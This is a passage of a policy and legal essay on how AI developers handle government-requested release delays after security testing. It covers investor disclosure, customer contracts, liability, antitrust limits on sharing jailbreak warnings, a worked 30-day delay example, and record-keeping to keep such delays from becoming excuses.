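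Another limit of materiality is that it concerns investors' money, so even a candid prospectus covers dangers to other people only as far as they might harm the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for them. This is a good reason not to treat securities law as a substitute for safety reporting.

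According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special share, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. New shareholders will have little power over release decisions and can do little about bad news except sell their shares, so they need accurate information about those decisions all the more.

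### Customers

A bank that plans to move its fraud checks to a new model in April may already have hired staff and cancelled an older system. American contract law usually excuses a supplier that can't perform because of a government order, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. Anthropic would therefore have had a strong defence in June 2026, when a letter backed by criminal penalties left it little choice.

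A government request may leave a company more exposed to claims from its customers than a formal order does. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and the White House later insisted that OpenAI had needed no permission. A customer with a firm delivery date in its contract could have cited that statement to argue that the delay was voluntary. This risk is one more reason to ask an official to put a request in writing, though a written request may still not count as an order.

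Customer contracts can deal with most of the problems caused by security-related delays. A developer should avoid promising a release date for any model that might be delayed this way, and should instead specify what happens if the model is late. For example, the developer could give notice within two business days of agreeing to a delay, keep the older model running at the old price, and let the customer leave without penalty after 60 days. The clause should cover government requests to delay a release as well as orders.

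Sudden withdrawal is worse for customers than a late launch because they have already built on the product. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the June order, saw its loss of access as a breach of contract and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. It blamed the government, arguing that officials had no authority to act. Other customers may seek compensation from the developer instead. A right to switch immediately to an older model would help customers far more than a refund, since it would keep their software running.

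### Does government testing protect a company in court?

Passing tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly doesn't protect an AI developer from lawsuits. In ordinary negligence cases, following official rules is evidence that a company took care, but it isn't conclusive. In 2009, the Supreme Court let a patient keep a verdict against the drug company Wyeth over a drug that had caused her to lose an arm, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning labels. Makers of certain high-risk medical devices are protected from many such claims, because Congress provided for it by statute and the agency reviews each device in depth. No statute gives CAISI's tests a similar effect.

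Two existing liability protections come closer, but neither fits well. A contractor that builds military equipment to the government's precise specifications can escape liability for the design, provided it warned officials of any dangers that it knew about and they didn't. This fits AI developers poorly because CAISI tests models but doesn't specify their design. The SAFETY Act of 2002 caps the liability of sellers who applied for and received Homeland Security's approval of their anti-terrorism technology, but it applies only after an act of terrorism.

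Testing can also weaken a company's legal position. If CAISI reports in March that a model writes working attacks on hospital systems, and the company launches it unchanged in April, a patient's lawyer will want to show the jury the March report. The company may also need the report for its own defence and be unable to use it, because the government can keep secret evidence out of court under the state secrets privilege, which sometimes ends a case. A developer should ask for an unclassified summary of each important test while the testers still remember what they did.

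A full liability shield from Congress would be a mistake. It would remove much of a company's reason to fix faults the government missed, and CAISI is too small to take on that responsibility. A better, narrower rule would bar lawsuits against a company merely for delaying a model at a security body's written request. The company would still be liable for what the model does.

Insurers have a similar difficulty, because they price risks using what customers tell them. An applicant that conceals an important test result may find its policy void when it claims. An insurer can't ask for classified results, but it can ask whether a security body has tested the model and whether the company followed the advice. Companies should also check their cover, because standard business-interruption policies generally require physical damage, so they wouldn't cover 19 days without a flagship model, and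 many cyber policies now exclude some attacks by states.

### What competitors may tell each other

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its rivals', so developers have good reason to warn each other. Antitrust law doesn't prevent that. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law added a specific exemption for such sharing, but it lapsed for some weeks in 2025, and Congress has since tended to renew it for short periods. A company should therefore check that the exemption is in force before relying on it.

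Antitrust risk starts when competitors discuss prices, customers or launch dates, or agree to hold products back. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A joint slowdown is an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was unsafe. A court might be more lenient about a pause on a dangerous model, but a company would take a legal risk by assuming so.

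An official's informal approval does not protect companies from antitrust law either. In 1940, oil companies told the Supreme Court that government employees had known of their scheme to raise prices, but the court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The FTC chairman's presence at the Force's meetings with the six companies may make a lawsuit from this administration unlikely, but states and private customers can also sue. The Defense Production Act does give an antitrust defence to companies that follow a government-approved voluntary agreement.

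The simplest safeguard for everyday warnings is to send them through CAISI. A company reports a fault to the centre, which warns the others without revealing whose launch the fault has affected. Where companies talk directly, engineers should exchange the technical details with a lawyer present and no sales staff in attendance.

### A worked case: 30 days and $0.33 billion

Suppose a listed developer has $40 billion in yearly revenue and expects a new model to raise it by 10%, or $4 billion a year. It plans to launch the model on April 1, 2027 and has told investors to expect $11 billion in revenue for the quarter from April to June. On March 15, the NSA tells the company's cleared security officer that the model passed a classified test of its ability to attack industrial equipment, and asks, but does not order, the company to wait until May 1.

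Thirty days without the gain cost $4 billion × 30 ÷ 365, or about $0.33 billion.

| Length of delay | Revenue lost | Share of the quarter's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $0.08 billion | 0.7% |
| 30 days | $0.33 billion | 3% |
| 90 days | $0.99 billion | 9% |

A 3% revenue shortfall may reduce profit by a much larger percentage. Say the company expected an operating profit of $1.1 billion for the quarter. Its data centres and staff cost nearly the same whether or not the model is on sale, so almost the whole $0.33 billion comes out of profit, which falls by up to 30%, a drop an investor would want to know about. Some of the money may only arrive later, if customers wait, but the company will permanently lose sales to any who sign with a rival in April.

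If the company thinks an early release might lead to an attack causing $10 billion in damage, delaying the release is worth the cost once it cuts the chance of that attack by 3.3 percentage points. For $1 billion in damage, the delay would have to cut the chance by 33 points. But most of the damage would fall on power companies and their customers rather than on the developer's shareholders, so a board that counts only shareholders' losses will release too early. Anthropic's directors can weigh the wider harm openly because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the company affects.

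The company then has to work out who hears what.

| Who | What they learn | What they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer, chief executive and two cleared directors | The classified result | |
| Lead engineer | What to change, and the result itself if cleared | The test questions |
| Full board | The kind of danger, the length and cost of the delay, the cleared directors' advice | How the attack works |
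| Finance chief and financial auditor | The new date and its effect on revenue | The classified result |
| Safety auditor | Unclassified tests, and that a classified one exists | The rest, unless cleared |
| Investors | The new date, a revised forecast, and security testing as the cause | Which test, and what it found |
| Customers with a promised date | The new date and their options, at the same time as investors | The same |
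| Competitors | Nothing before the public does | |

Everyone in the table who hears before the public must stop trading the company's shares from March 15. That includes the federal officials involved. A 2012 law forbids them to trade on what they learn at work. Outside partners with early access are easier to forget. A bank testing the model can see that the launch is slipping, and it may also have a trading desk. Its agreement should keep the model and its timetable away from anyone who trades shares.

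The cleared directors meet on March 16 and advise accepting the 30 days, provided that partners in the power industry keep their access. The full board agrees on March 17. On March 18 the company announces that the model will launch on May 1, that it is completing security tests with the US government, and that revenue for the quarter will be about $10.7 billion. If officials object to mentioning the government, the company can just say "security testing" instead. It may not blame a shortage of chips, because that would be lying to investors.

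### Who owns the decision

The company should keep the decision to release, because it knows the product and will be legally responsible for it. A security body can advise or, if it has the legal power, issue an order, but a request should never transfer the decision to the agency unless this is stated explicitly. The chief executive would propose a release, and the board's safety committee would approve or refuse it. The full board would decide how to respond to a government request, but could not overrule a refusal the committee made on safety grounds.

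For each release, the company would keep one record with an open part and a classified part. The open part would state who made the decision and when, which agencies tested which version, what each agency asked for and whether that was an order, what the delay cost, and who disagreed. The classified findings would be kept in an approved room, and the open part would give a page number wherever something was left out. The page numbers would let an auditor without a clearance see that, say, three paragraphs are missing and ask the cleared directors to vouch for them.

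The engineers should write down their own recommendation before the government's result arrives. This takes almost no effort, and the record later shows whether the company changed its mind because of the test or had already decided.

Ninety days after a model's release, the company would publish the open part, except for anything an agency has shown in writing to be classified. Once a year it would also publish the number of delays requested, the total days lost and how often it refused, including for models that were never released. A partial precedent is the federal law that, since 2015, has let telephone and internet companies publish how many secret national-security demands they receive, in broad bands such as 0 to 499. AI releases are few enough for narrower bands, perhaps 0 to 2 and 3 to 5, which would hide a single rejected model but still reveal repeated rejections.

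### When approval becomes an excuse

One objection is that security involvement gives companies an excuse. A developer whose model is late because it performs badly could hint that security testing caused the delay, and so keep its share price up. After an accident, it could say that the government had examined the model and raised no concerns, and a defence lawyer could cite a statement like Lutnick's about approving Fable 5. Directors might also stop thinking about safety once a body with access to more secret information has examined the model.

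The objection is right that companies would be tempted to use security bodies' involvement to excuse delays or reassure customers, but leaving those bodies out would not remove the temptation, since companies already make similar use of private auditors and their own safety reports. Specific records help limit this misuse. A company that blames a delay on security testing has to name the agency and the date of the request in a document its auditor will read, and an executive who invents a request is lying to investors. A claim that the government tested a model should include the version, the risks covered and the date. A customer who reads "CAISI tested this version for cyber risks in March" can then see that nobody in government checked it for help with pathogens.

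The record can't expose deception if the company and the agency are both willing to mislead the public. An agency that wants a model for its own operations might raise no concerns, and the company might prefer not to ask why. Only someone with a security clearance and no stake in the launch could detect this, such as a cleared auditor who reports to the safety committee or an inspector general who can read the agency's side of the correspondence.
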